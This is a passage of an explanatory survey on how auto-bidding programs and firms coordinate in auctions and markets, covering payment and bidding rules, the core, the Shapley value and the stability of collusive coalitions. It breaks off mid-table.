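The condition on Δ implies the stronger result that no other way of coordinating can win more value in the long run. Under this condition, even a member that wins every auction in which it represents the coalition makes a profit on average. Its program keeps lowering λ in response, so its bids rise without limit. Eventually the coalition wins every item, always through the member that values it most. In the uniform example with four members, the total value is 0.8 per auction. The coalition also has 0.3 of utility left over, which the programs would spend on more ads if any were left to buy.

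### When members differ

If all members have the same distribution of values and use the same program, their expected shares of the coalition's utility and value are equal, both at the baseline and under coordination. Any guaranteed rise in the expected total is therefore also a guaranteed rise in each member's expected share. The total and per-member guarantees can differ only when members have different value distributions or programs.

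Guan and colleagues extend their results on total gains, but not per-member gains, to members whose values follow different distributions. If Δ is at least zero, the coalition's expected total utility rises by at least Δ per auction. Most of the earlier proof still works, because the saving or loss is the same whichever member has the highest value. But members no longer have the highest value equally often, so one may collect most of the savings while another takes most of the losses.

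The result about total value requires that each member would profit on average if it won every item for which it had the highest value and paid the outside bid each time. Otherwise, a member might have to hold back to meet its constraint, and the coalition could lose an item that another member could have afforded. When every member satisfies this condition, the coalition wins at least as much total value in the long run as it would through independent bidding or any other way of coordinating, but each member doesn't necessarily win more.

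A two-ad example shows how a member can lose from coordination. The first ad is worth 10 to B and nothing to A, and the outside bid is 2. The second is worth 10 to A and 6 to B, and the outside bid is 5. If they bid independently, B wins the first ad for 2. Its profit of 8 lets it overbid on the second ad and beat A's bid of 12. If they coordinate, only A bids on the second ad and wins it for 5, so B no longer gets that ad.

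| | A's value | A's spending | B's value | B's spending | Total value | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Coordinated | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 13 |

Both totals rise, and B's utility rises from 2 to 8. But B's value, which its program is supposed to maximize, falls by 6.

### Which total members can share

Guan and colleagues' argument that members could redistribute the gain is about utility. It is much harder to apply to value, because one member can pay another but can't transfer an ad view that has already happened.

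Money can replace lost value if the member that receives it has something to buy. Suppose a third member, C, won a value of 8 before it joined but now wins only 5 and has spent 5, the most its constraint allows. Another member pays C 6. If an ad worth 3 is available for 9, C can now buy it. This brings its value back to 8, and its spending minus the payment is also 8, which just satisfies the constraint. Here a payment of 6 restored 3 of value, but the rate depends on which ads are on sale.

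In the two-ad example, a payment wouldn't help B, because B already has 8 left to spend under its constraint and no other ads to spend it on. Successful coalitions in Guan and colleagues' model are often in this situation. When the condition on Δ holds, the members eventually win every item in the auctions they enter, so one member can win more only if another wins less. To gain, B would have to advertise somewhere else, or A would have to let B have the ad.

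### A per-member guarantee without payments

Since Chen and colleagues rule out payments between members, they try to protect each member through the bidding itself.

Each member in their model maximizes utility and has a fixed budget for the whole series of auctions. Budgets and value distributions can differ between members. To make a budget last, a program bids v/(1 + λ) for an item worth v, a method known as adaptive pacing. With λ = 0.25, it bids 8 for an item worth 10. It raises λ when it is spending too fast and lowers λ when spending too slowly, though never below zero.

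When all members do this independently, their λs settle at fixed levels under a technical condition on how spending responds to λ. Each member then either spends its budget at an even rate or bids its full value and has budget left over. Each member's utility at this point is the baseline that a coordination rule has to match.

Chen and colleagues first prove that a coalition never needs more than one nonzero bid at a time. Under any plan, it can keep its highest bid and set the others to zero, and the same member will win the same items and pay no more than before. They call a plan with at most one nonzero bid at a time a bid rotation. The coalition then has to choose only who bids and how much.

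A simpler rule, Coordinated Pacing, submits only the highest paced bid, v/(1 + λ), among the members. It then updates each member's λ based on what that member paid. If all members have the same budget and the same distribution of values, each does strictly better than the baseline in the long run. For any given λ, members spend less than before because they no longer bid against each other. Those with tight budgets can therefore lower λ and win more items from outsiders.

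### How Coordinated Pacing starves a weak member

The rule can fail when members differ. Chen and colleagues show this with a strong member, a weak member and an outside bid that is always zero. In a simplified version of their example, every item is worth 1 to the strong member and a random amount between 0 and 1 to the weak member. Each member has a budget of 1/3 per auction.

Suppose the members bid independently. If the strong member bid its full value, it would win every auction and pay the weak member's bid, which averages 1/2. That would exceed the strong member's budget, so it lowers its bid to about 0.816 and spends exactly 1/3 per auction. The weak member wins when it values the item above 0.816, in about 18% of auctions.

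Under Coordinated Pacing, the strong member pays nothing when it wins, so its budget no longer limits it. It bids its full value and becomes the representative every time, so the weak member never wins again.

The weak member had been winning only because its own bids used up the strong member's budget. Coordinated Pacing removed competition inside the coalition, and with it the weak member's chance of winning. Choosing the member with the highest value, as Guan and colleagues do, would have the same effect here.

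### Hybrid Coordinated Pacing

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues' second rule, Hybrid Coordinated Pacing, holds an internal election that copies independent bidding. Each member has two parameters, λ for the election and μ for the real auction. The member with the highest v/(1 + λ) wins the election and bids v/(1 + μ) in the real auction, while the others bid zero. Afterward, the rule updates each member's μ using what that member paid and its λ using what that member would have paid under independent bidding.

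Suppose the two highest election bids are 9 and 8, and the outside bid is 5. The member that bid 9 represents the coalition and wins the item for 5. If the members had bid independently, it would have paid 8. The rule therefore updates the member's λ using the hypothetical payment of 8, and its μ using the actual payment of 5.

The agency can do this without seeing the outside bids in advance, because it can infer the outside bid from the winner's price. The agency also keeps μ at or below λ, so a representative never bids less in the real auction than it did in the election. If the representative loses the auction, it would also have lost under independent bidding, and the imagined payment is zero. The imagined payment is also zero if the representative wins at a price above its election bid, since that bid would not have won.

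Since λ changes exactly as it would under independent bidding, it settles at the same level. A member therefore has at least the same chances to win as at the baseline, but pays only the outside bid. If its budget is tight, it can use the savings to lower μ and win more items, none of which costs more than it is worth. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, no member does worse than the baseline and all but at most one do strictly better.

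The table compares the rules in the simplified example and adds a case in which the strong member pays the weak one. The figures are long-run average utilities per auction.

| | Strong member | Weak member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bidding | 0.483 | 0.017 | 0.500 |
| Coordinated Pacing | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Hybrid Coordinated Pacing | 0.816 | 0.167 | 0.983 |
| Coordinated Pacing, strong pays weak 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.175 | 1.000 |

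Hybrid Coordinated Pacing increases the weak member's utility almost tenfold, and the strong member gains as well. The total is slightly lower than under Coordinated Pacing because the weak member sometimes wins items that are worth more to the strong one. If payments were possible, both members would do better under Coordinated Pacing with a payment of 0.175 from the strong member to the weak one. The strong member could easily afford this, since it spends nothing in the auctions. Without payments, this coalition therefore gets about 1.7% less than its possible total.

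Chen and colleagues prove that when members have the same budget and distribution of values, both rules reach the highest possible total in the long run, even compared with a planner who knows every value and outside bid in advance. They leave open how close the rules come to that total when members differ.

Chen and colleagues' per-member guarantee also takes effect more slowly than Guan and colleagues' result for identical members, which holds on average over any number of auctions. Its bound on how far a member can fall short of its baseline shrinks with the fourth root of the number of auctions, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many auctions.

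### A member that gains nothing

A per-member guarantee ensures that no member loses, but it doesn't ensure that the gain is shared fairly. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two members that have no budget limits. The first member's values are uniform between 0 and 2, and the second's fall either between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5. The outside bid is uniform between 1 and 5.

Without budget limits, both members bid their full values when they bid independently. The first member can win only when the second member's value is below 1. The outside bid is always at least 1, so it always sets the first member's price. Coordination can't lower that price, so the first member gains nothing.

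The second member does gain. When an item is worth at least 4 to the second member, the first member's bid is sometimes above the outside bid and raises the price. If the first member doesn't bid, the second saves the difference, an average of about 0.01 per auction. This saving requires the first member's cooperation, but the first member gets none of it and so has no reason either to join or to refuse. Even a tiny payment from the second member would give it a reason to join.

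### Money or exposure

Chen and colleagues reject payments to members because advertisers mainly want exposure. But the members in their model maximize value minus payment, so a dollar saved is worth as much to them as a dollar's worth of ads. The weak member in the table would therefore accept a payment of 0.175 even if it never won an auction.

The objection fits Guan and colleagues' model better. In that model, money matters to a program only as far as the constraint requires, and cash can't always replace the value that a member has lost. Yet Guan and colleagues are the ones who suggest redistribution. Their suggestion makes sense if the advertiser using the program wants profit and sets a return target as a convenient way to pursue it. Such an advertiser might welcome a rebate even though it is of no use to the program.

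Money can also be worth more than its face value to a member with a tight budget. In Chen and colleagues' model, a member with λ = 0.25 buys only items worth at least 1.25 times their price. With another dollar in its budget, it could buy about $1.25 of value.

Hybrid Coordinated Pacing produces some of the records an agency would need to work out compensation, because it calculates what a member would have paid for an item under independent bidding. Subtracting the actual price gives the member's saving on that item. However, the calculation depends on the agency knowing what each item is worth to its clients, which both papers assume.

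In the stricter setting that Romano and colleagues study, the agency can only charge its clients, so it could not pay this compensation. Decarolis and colleagues allow no payments between clients, but their agency still maximizes total profit, choosing only among bids that give no single client a reason to leave and bid alone. Each client therefore gets at least what it would get by leaving, whereas Chen and colleagues guarantee each client at least its baseline.

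The last row of the table shows a strong case for payments when members care about profit. When members care about exposure, the agency has to protect the ads themselves. Guan and colleagues leave open how to design a rule that improves every member's results when members differ.

Bid rotation is a partial answer. An agency could run each member's program as if it were bidding independently and send only the highest bid to the auction. It would then tell the programs the prices they would have paid without coordination, as Hybrid Coordinated Pacing does. Every member would win the same ads as at the baseline, for the same price or less.

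In the two-ad example, B would still win both ads, but for 7 instead of 14. A would still win nothing, and the total value would stay at 16 instead of rising to 20. The second ad is worth more to A than to B, and A would be willing to pay for it. But B's program would not give up the ad for any amount of cash unless it could spend the cash on other ads.

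## Which divisions keep members and subgroups from leaving

A coalition can pay every member more than it would earn alone and still break up, because two or more members may earn more by leaving together. An agency that compensates each losing client therefore also has to consider what groups of its clients could earn without the rest.

In cooperative game theory, the coalition value of a group S, written v(S), is the largest total utility its members can secure by acting together. The standard model, which Serrano (2007) surveys in *Cooperative Games*, assumes that agents outside a group cannot change its value. Real auctions often break this assumption, but where it holds, an agent that leaves earns the same whatever the others do, so its outside option equals its baseline.

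### Stable divisions and the core

Suppose a coalition N earns v(N) and pays each agent i an amount xᵢ, with the payments adding up to v(N). The division is individually rational if xᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every agent, so that nobody would earn more alone. The core consists of the divisions that pass the same test for every group S:

Σ xᵢ (over all i in S) ≥ v(S).

If a group receives less than v(S), its members can leave, earn v(S) and share the difference, so that each of them gains.

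With two agents, every individually rational division is in the core. In the earlier example, A and B earn 4 each alone and 10 together, so any division of the 10 that gives each at least 4 is stable. With three agents, any of the three pairs might also leave, and sometimes no division satisfies all of them.

Suppose each of three agents earns 0 alone, any two can earn 8 together, and all three can earn 10. An equal split gives each agent 3.33, which is more than it would earn alone. But agents 1 and 2 receive only 6.67 between them and could earn 8 without agent 3. If they leave and take 4 each, agent 3 earns 0 and can offer agent 1 a partnership in which agent 1 gets 5 and agent 3 gets 3. Agent 2 is then left out and can offer agent 3 an equal split of 8, and so on. Whenever a pair leaves, the three agents' total falls from 10 to 8.

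No other division of the 10 would stop this. To keep any pair from leaving, the payments must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 8, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 8 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 8. Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 24, so the payments must total at least 12. The coalition has only 10, so the core is empty.

Such a coalition could still survive if leaving were costly. Under the equal split, a pair gains 1.33 by leaving, so a cancellation fee of 0.67 per agent would be enough to keep the pair in.

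### When a stable division exists

In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the exact condition for the core to contain at least one division. Serrano explains it as a time-sharing arrangement. Each agent divides its time among the groups it belongs to, and w(S) is the fraction of time for which group S operates. The core is nonempty if and only if no such timetable earns more than the full coalition does:

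Σ w(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every set of weights between 0 and 1 in which, for each agent, the weights of the groups containing it add up to 1.

When every pair can earn 8, each pair could operate half the time, which would keep every agent fully occupied. The three pairs would earn 4 each, or 12 in total. This is more than 10, so the condition fails.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a division is in the core, each group S receives at least v(S), so a timetable can't earn more than the sum of w(S) times what the members of S receive. Each agent's payment enters that sum with weights that add up to 1, so the sum is v(N). The converse relies on the duality theorem of linear programming, which implies that the smallest total that satisfies every smaller group equals the most that any timetable of those groups can earn. In the example, both amounts are 12.

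With three agents, the condition is usually quick to check. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, consider games in which combining groups never lowers their total value. The core of such a game is nonempty exactly when the three pair values add up to no more than 2v(N). If the three agents together earn 10 and every pair earns the same amount, a stable division exists only if each pair earns at most about 6.67.

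### The Shapley value

A nonempty core can contain very different divisions. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can earn 9 together, while either of them can earn only 2 with agent 3. As before, each agent earns 0 alone and all three earn 10 together. The pair values add up to 13, which is below 20, so stable divisions exist.

If the coalition splits its total of 10 equally, agents 1 and 2 get 6.67 between them, so they would leave to earn 9 together. To keep them, the coalition can pay agent 3 at most 1. Payments of 5, 5 and 0 would work, and so would 8, 1 and 1, even though agents 1 and 2 contribute exactly the same.

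The Shapley value picks a single division. If the agents join one at a time, each raises the value of the group by some amount when it arrives. The Shapley value pays each agent the average of these contributions over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and Pᵢ is the set of agents that joined before i.

| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
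|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Agents 1 and 2 together receive exactly 9, so they would neither gain nor lose by leaving. If they could earn 9.3 on their own, the Shapley value would assign 0.9 to agent 3 and 9.1 to the two of them. They would then leave, even though a division giving agent 3 at most 0.7 would have kept them.

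The main argument for the Shapley value is fairness rather than stability. Serrano presents the core as a prediction of what agents will accept when they are free to regroup, and the Shapley value as a proposal for what they ought to receive, on the principle that agents who contribute more should earn more. The Shapley value specifies a division even when the core is empty. For instance, when every pair can earn 8, it gives the equal split, which every pair would reject.

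Dehez and Pacini give an exact test for three agents that earn nothing alone. The Shapley value is in the core if and only if the value of the best pair, plus a quarter of the combined value of the other two pairs, is no more than v(N). Here that sum is 9 + (2 + 2)/4 = 10, exactly v(N), so the division just passes. Only the best pair needs checking, because if it has no reason to leave, neither do the other pairs.

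### Convex games

In a convex game, an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Formally, for any two groups A and B,

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

A convex game always has a stable division, and it is easy to find. The agents line up in any order, and each is paid what it adds on joining. When a member of any group S joins, the members of S ahead of it in line are already there, perhaps along with other agents. By convexity, it adds at least as much as it would add to those earlier members alone. The members of S therefore receive at least v(S) in total and cannot gain by leaving together. This holds for every order, and so for the average over all orders, which means the Shapley value is in the core. *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (Shapley, 1965) shows that the Shapley value is the center of gravity of the core's corner points.

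Convexity is stricter than stability requires. The example in which agents 1 and 2 can earn 9 is not convex, because agent 1 adds 9 to agent 2 alone but only 8 to agents 2 and 3 together. Dehez and Pacini calculate that, if all combinations of pair values are equally likely, the Shapley value is stable in 64% of the three-agent games that have a stable division. Only 30% of those games are convex.

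In one of their examples, three agents can earn 25, 15 and 20 alone. Agents 1 and 2 can earn 40 together, agents 1 and 3 can earn 69, and agents 2 and 3 can earn 66. If all three together earn less than 91, no division is stable. At least one division is stable if they earn 91 or more, but the Shapley value is stable only from 97, and the game is convex only from 115. A coalition that earns 94 could therefore keep all its members, but not by using the Shapley value.

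### Auctions with many identical items

Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key, in *A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions*, apply these ideas to Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auctions, which extend the second-price rule to more than one item. A VCG auction allocates the items to maximize the winners' total reported value, then charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner takes part. A group of bidders can gain by misreporting their values together, although no bidder can gain by misreporting alone.

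Suppose such an auction sells two identical items to five bidders who want one each. Three of them belong to a coalition and value an item at 10, 9 and 8, while the two outsiders value it at 5 and 2. If everyone bids honestly, the members with values of 10 and 9 win. Each keeps the third member from getting an item worth 8, so each pays 8, and the three members earn 2, 1 and 0.

The coalition can instead let the first member bid for everyone. This member bids 10 for one item and 9 for another, while the other two members bid zero. It wins both items, displacing only outsiders, and pays 5 + 2 = 7. It then passes one item to the second member. The coalition has paid 7 for items worth 19, so its total utility is 12 instead of 3.

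Using one bidder saves money on top of what the coalition saves when the third member doesn't bid. If the first two members bid separately, each would pay 5, the highest losing bid, for a total of 10. A single bidder that wins both items pays 5 for one and 2 for the other, for a total of 7.

| Group | Coalition value |
|---|---|
| First member alone | 2 |
| Second member alone | 1 |
| Third member alone | 0 |
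| First and second | 6 |
| First and third | 5 |
| Second and third | 4 |
| All three | 12 |

The third member earns nothing alone, but it adds 3 to what either of the other members earns alone and 6 to what the two earn together. When the first two collude without it, its bid of 8 is the highest outside bid, and they pay 8 + 5 = 13. When it joins them, they pay 7. If it joins only the first member, the second member still wins one of the items, and the price of the other falls only from 8 to 5.

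The general reason is that each bidder who joins stops competing against the coalition, which helps the coalition more when fewer strong rivals remain to take that bidder's place. Bachrach proved that the resulting game is convex whenever bidders have diminishing marginal values, meaning that no bidder values an extra item more than the one before. The core is therefore never empty and contains the Shapley value. In the example, the members receive 5, 4 and 3 under the Shapley value, so every pair receives at least 7 and could earn no more than 6 by leaving.

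A bidder that wants only one item has diminishing marginal values, so the theorem also covers an ordinary second-price auction. In the earlier example, where the two members value the item at 10 and 8 and the outside bid is 5, the Shapley value gives them 3.5 and 1.5.

These divisions require cash payments between members. The third member wins no item and receives its 3 only for not competing with the others. The second member could bring about the division by paying 2 to the first and 3 to the third in return for its item. The theorem also assumes that the bidders maximize utility, know one another's values and can make binding agreements. It does not cover auto-bidders that maximize value under a return-on-spend constraint.

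Kudva and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information*, likewise describe the VCG auction as highly vulnerable when bidders can coordinate bids and transfer payments and items among themselves. Each bidder in their model wants either a fixed number of items or none. A bidder that needs two items gains no value until it gets the second, so its marginal values rise and Bachrach's proof does not apply.

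### Buying a route through a network

The results change when a buyer needs several sellers at once. In *Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions*, Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam (2016) study a buyer that wants a route between two points in a network. Each link has its own owner, and only the owner knows what it costs to provide. The buyer asks every owner for its cost and chooses the route with the lowest reported total. It pays the owner of each link on that route the reported cost of the cheapest route that avoids the link, minus the reported costs of the other links on the chosen route.

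Suppose the cheapest route has three links that cost 1 each, and the only alternative has two links that cost 2 each. If all three owners on the cheapest route report their true costs, each receives 4 − 2 = 2 and earns 1. If they all report zero, the buyer still chooses their route but pays each of them 4, so each earns 3. An owner can't raise its own payment by lowering its report, but doing so raises its partners' payments.

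One of these owners can earn 1, two can earn 4 together, and all three can earn 9. Each owner who joins adds more than the one before (1, then 3, then 5), so the game is convex. Bachrach and his coauthors prove that the game is always convex when all members are on the cheapest route and, whichever of them drops out, the best remaining route uses none of the others. The game is also convex when all members are on a single costlier route and can undercut the cheapest one by reporting costs of zero. In the same network, the two owners on the alternative route have costs of 2 each and would receive 3 each if they reported zero, so they would earn 2 together instead of nothing. In both cases, the Shapley value is stable and quick to compute.

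A coalition needs transfers when its members are on different routes. If one owner on the alternative route reports a cost of 100, that route appears to cost 102, and a partner on the cheap route receives 100 instead of 2. The owner that exaggerated its cost sells nothing, so its partner has to pay it to cooperate. Together the two can block both routes, so only the buyer's willingness to pay limits what they can earn.

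A different network has no stable division at all. It offers three routes:

- The cheap route has two links and costs 8 in total.
- The middle route has one link and costs 10. Its owner is not in the coalition.
- The expensive route has two links and costs 12 in total.

When everyone reports honestly, the two owners on the cheap route receive 6 each and earn 4 together. If both report zero, they receive 10 each and together earn 20 − 8 = 12. The two owners on the expensive route normally earn nothing. If they report zero while everyone else is honest, the buyer chooses their route and pays them 8 each, so together they earn 16 − 12 = 4.

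All four owners together can still earn only 12, because the middle route caps the payment to each link at 10 and the coalition's cheapest way to earn anything costs 8. The cheap pair can therefore demand the full 12 and the expensive pair can demand 4, so no division of 12 satisfies both.

The expensive pair's claim to 4 depends on the cheap pair reporting honestly after the coalition breaks up. Bachrach and colleagues explicitly assume this, but the cheap pair would have good reason to keep colluding.

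They suggest that an empty core could hinder collusion, since members who can't agree on shares may never form a lasting group. In this network, though, an empty core would give the buyer little protection, because the cheap pair can collude without the expensive pair and still raise the buyer's bill from 12 to 20.

Computation could be another barrier. Finding a coalition's most profitable set of reports is NP-complete in general, so no known method works efficiently on every network. But the groups for which Bachrach and colleagues prove convexity don't face this problem, because their best strategy is to report zero.

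### An agency with a minimum for each client

In Romano and colleagues' more practical approach, an advertising agency gives each client i a minimum expected utility, tᵢ, instead of checking every group of clients. One natural choice for tᵢ is the client's baseline. The agency then looks for the bids and charges that produce the highest total.

Let rᵢ be the expected value of the ads that client i wins, πᵢ the expected price that the auction charges for them, and qᵢ the amount that the client pays the agency. A negative qᵢ means that the agency pays the client. The agency maximizes

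Σ (rᵢ − πᵢ)

subject to two conditions:

- rᵢ − qᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every client, so that each one gets its minimum.
- Σ qᵢ ≥ Σ πᵢ, so that the clients' payments cover the agency's bill.

The charges cancel out of the total, so an agency that can set any charges can choose the bids first and divide the surplus afterwards. Romano and colleagues prove this by taking the bids with the highest total and charging each client rᵢ − tᵢ. Every client then gets exactly its minimum, and the agency keeps the rest. They assume that some set of bids would give every client its minimum even if each paid for its own ads, so the highest total is large enough to cover all the minimums.

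An agency competing for clients would probably have to keep less for itself, which it could do by lowering its charges without changing any bids.

### When the agency may never pay a client

The stricter version also requires qᵢ ≥ 0. The agency can still give a client cheap or free ads, but it cannot share the gains with a client that wins no ads, so the choice of bids now affects how the gains are divided.

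Romano and colleagues give an example in which the best plan is random. With all their amounts multiplied by three, two clients value a click at 3 each and one outsider bids 2. The auction sells two ad positions that are equally likely to attract a click. If both clients win, the outsider is the highest loser and each client pays 2, so their total utility is 2. If only one client competes, there are two serious bidders for two positions, so the client can bid almost nothing, let the outsider take the other position, and earn nearly 3.

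Letting one client compete gives the higher total, but the other client gets nothing. If each client must receive at least some small amount, an agency that can make payments passes some of the winner's money to the other client. An agency that can't make payments can either let both clients win every time, for a total of 2, or toss a coin to decide which one competes, which keeps the total at 3 and gives each client an expected 1.5.

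Randomizing replaces a payment by dividing the chance of winning instead of the proceeds. In a long series of auctions, the clients could take turns, much as members do under Chen and colleagues' bid rotation. The guarantee applies only on average, so in a single auction one client still ends up with nothing.

### Finding the bids

The number of possible bid combinations grows very quickly, reaching about 10 trillion with 10 clients and 20 possible bids for each. Romano and colleagues avoid checking them all by proving that clients with higher values should never bid less than clients with lower values. This lets them represent the problem as a network with one point for each combination of a client and a bid. A path through the network picks one bid for each client, and the length of each step measures how much utility it contributes. Finding the best bids becomes a shortest-path problem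 on a network with about 200 points and fewer than 2,000 connections.

Bids can also take any value within a range, so the algorithm first chooses a limited list. It keeps splitting the range in half until an outside bid is unlikely to fall inside any given piece. Rounding a client's bid down to the bottom of its piece then rarely changes which position the client wins, and it never raises the price. The resulting plan comes within any chosen margin ε of the highest total and gives each client at least its minimum less ε. Computing time grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

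When the agency can't pay clients, it needs a probability for every combination of bids, and the number of combinations is again enormous. Romano and colleagues solve this version through its dual, a related problem with only a few variables, in which each client's minimum has a weight. For any set of weights, the shortest-path method can find the bid combination that matters most. The algorithm repeats this search with different weights until it can build the random plan, with the same kind of guarantee.

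### Is the core too costly to compute?

Neither version ensures that groups of clients will stay. In the example where agents 1 and 2 can earn 9 together, suppose an agency sets every client's minimum at 0 and splits the 10 equally. Each client gets well above its minimum, but clients 1 and 2 would still gain by leaving together. Decarolis and colleagues' agency has the same weakness, since it checks only whether a single client would leave.

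Romano and colleagues considered using the core, as Bachrach had done for multi-unit auctions, but rejected it mainly because computation time grows exponentially with the number of clients. The agency would have to work out what every possible group of clients could earn on its own. A coalition of 10 has 1,023 such groups, and a coalition of 30 has more than a billion.

Their objection is much weaker for convex games. An agency that knows its game is convex can find a stable division by adding its clients one at a time and paying each the value it adds to the group, which requires only one new coalition value per client. However, Bachrach's theorem is about identical items in a VCG auction. Ad positions usually differ in quality, and many ad auctions use other pricing rules, so an agency could not assume its game is convex.

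The agency could still check the groups most likely to leave, such as clients with the same parent company or clients that a rival agency is trying to recruit as a group. Passing this check would not prove that a division is in the core, but clients that don't know of one another are unlikely to leave together.

### Checking rewards before work starts

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, propose a framework for AI agents that checks less than Romano and colleagues do, but checks it before the coalition begins work. In this framework, agents from different organizations form a temporary team whenever a task needs skills that no single organization has. Their medical example needs agents that can read intake forms, interpret scans, suggest a diagnosis, check insurance coverage and explain the results to the patient.

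The organization with the task searches its nearest neighbors in the network first, then those further away. For each possible team, the algorithm checks that the members have all the required skills and can complete the work. It also checks that the expected reward covers their combined costs, including communication, and that the reward can be divided to cover each member's own costs. Among the teams that pass, it picks the one that needs the least effort.

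By the compensation argument, the two checks on money amount to the same test, with each member's outside option set to zero. Yang and Zhu justify setting it to zero by assuming that only one task is available at a time, and they leave competing tasks for future work.

In a simulated network of 40 organizations, the algorithm found a team of three with a total cost of 4.51 and a reward of 8.25. This leaves a surplus of 3.74, but the framework doesn't determine how to divide it. No two of the three together have all five skills, so if they were the only organizations available, any division of the reward that covered each member's costs would be in the core.

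But other organizations in the network have some of the same skills. The team's third member only checks insurance coverage. Suppose the other two could replace it with an organization that would do the job at cost, reducing the surplus by only 0.1. They would then have a reason to switch if the third member asked for more than that, even though the task requires someone in its role.

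## How outsiders' reactions change the reward for leaving

In many markets, what a group can earn depends on what everyone else does, but the core assumes it doesn't. If most members of a coalition hold back from competing, a member that leaves can benefit from their restraint without holding back itself. It may then earn more than it did inside, even if the coalition paid it well above its baseline.

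### A market with three firms

Suppose three identical firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 1 minus their total output. *On the Stability of Collusion* (d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, 1986) uses this market to study when firms stay in a coalition. If the other firms together produce X, a firm that produces q earns q(1 − X − q), which is highest when q = (1 − X)/2.

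When all three firms choose independently, each produces 1/4. The price is 1/4, so each firm earns 1/16, or 0.0625. If they act as one seller, they produce 1/2 in total and the price rises to 1/2. Together they earn 0.25, or about 0.083 each, which is more than each earns independently.

Suppose one firm leaves and the other two stay together. The market then has two sellers, each producing 1/3 and earning 1/9, or 0.111. The leaver keeps all of its 0.111, while the remaining two firms share theirs. Those two still produce a total of 1/3, as they did in the full coalition, but the leaver doubles its output from 1/6 to 1/3.

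| | Leaver earns | Each other firm earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| One leaves, the others stay together | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.222 |
| One leaves, the others split up | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

Any of the three agents could leave and earn 0.111 if the other two stay together. Keeping all three would therefore require at least 0.333, but the coalition earns only 0.25, so no division can keep everyone. If the other two would split up after a departure, the leaver would get only 0.0625, and an equal split of the 0.25 would be enough to keep all three.

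Models differ in what they assume about the agents outside a group. Wolansky (2015), in *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games*, calculates what a group earns when all the others unite. In the three-firm market, a firm that leaves does better if the other two stay together than if they separate. *Values for Environments with Externalities* takes a weighted average over the ways outsiders might group together. With an equal split in this market, leaving is profitable on average if the chance that the other two stay together is above 3/7, or about 43%.

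### When merging lowers profits

The two firms that stay together after a departure earn 0.111 between them, but would earn 0.125 if they split up. A merger of two of the three firms therefore reduces their joint profit, a possibility that Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) pointed out in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*.

The merged firms lose because of the third firm's reaction. They cut their combined output from 1/2 to 1/3 to raise the price, and the third firm responds by expanding from 1/4 to 1/3. If it had kept its output at 1/4, the merged firms could have produced 3/8 and earned 0.141, more than they earned apart. The third firm's profit rises from 0.0625 to 0.111.

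The same calculation works for any number of firms. If m firms merge and r firms stay outside, the merging firms' joint profit changes from m/(m + r + 1)² to 1/(r + 2)². Their joint profit rises only if m is greater than (r + 1)². With one outsider, at least five firms must merge for the merger to be profitable, and with two outsiders, at least ten. The merging firms must always make up more than 80% of the firms in the market.

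A coalition's threat to break up if a member leaves is credible when the remaining members would earn more apart, as the remaining two would in the three-firm market. In a market of ten firms, the remaining nine would earn 0.012 each if they stayed together but only 0.008 each if they all split up. They would probably stay together, and the leaver would earn 0.111, more than four times the 0.025 it received in the full coalition.

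An agency might keep its coalition together even when its clients would gain from dissolving it. If one client cancels its contract, the agency's software can keep coordinating the others.

### Leaving a bidding coalition

In a second-price auction for a single item, an agent that leaves the coalition doesn't benefit from the remaining members holding back bids, because the strongest of them still bids. It can benefit when an auction sells several items.

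In the earlier auction of two identical items, the members with values of 10, 9 and 8 earn 12 together, and an equal split of 4 each is in the core. But that result assumes that everyone outside a group bids honestly. If the member with a value of 10 leaves, the other two do best by continuing to collude and bidding for only one item. The leaver then wins the other item at the highest outside bid of 5 and earns 5, more than its equal share of 4.

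By the same reasoning, the second member could earn 4 by leaving on its own, and the third could not earn anything. The coalition can cover all these outside options, which total 9. The Shapley value, which pays the members 5, 4 and 3, gives none of them a reason to leave on their own.

A coalition can also make leaving less attractive. In Chen and colleagues' model, members with tight budgets use their savings to win more items from outsiders. A client that left would face these stronger rivals, so it could do worse than if the coalition had never formed.

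### Internal and external stability

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, separate the question of who leaves from the question of who joins. A coalition is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving while the others stay together. It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A coalition that meets both conditions is stable.

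In one model, a coalition of identical firms sets the price for the whole market. Each outsider accepts this price and produces until another unit would cost more to make than it sells for. The coalition has to restrict its output to keep the price up, so outsiders sell more at the same price and always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had noticed in 1950 that this advantage makes mergers hard to form, writing that other firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation."

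A member gains by leaving only if it would earn more as an outsider after the departure than it earns as a member before it. Its departure lowers the price, and it then has to sell at that lower price, so it may do better to stay.

In one example, n firms face a demand of n(1 − p) at price p, and producing q costs a firm q²/2. The table shows the profits when n is 10.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
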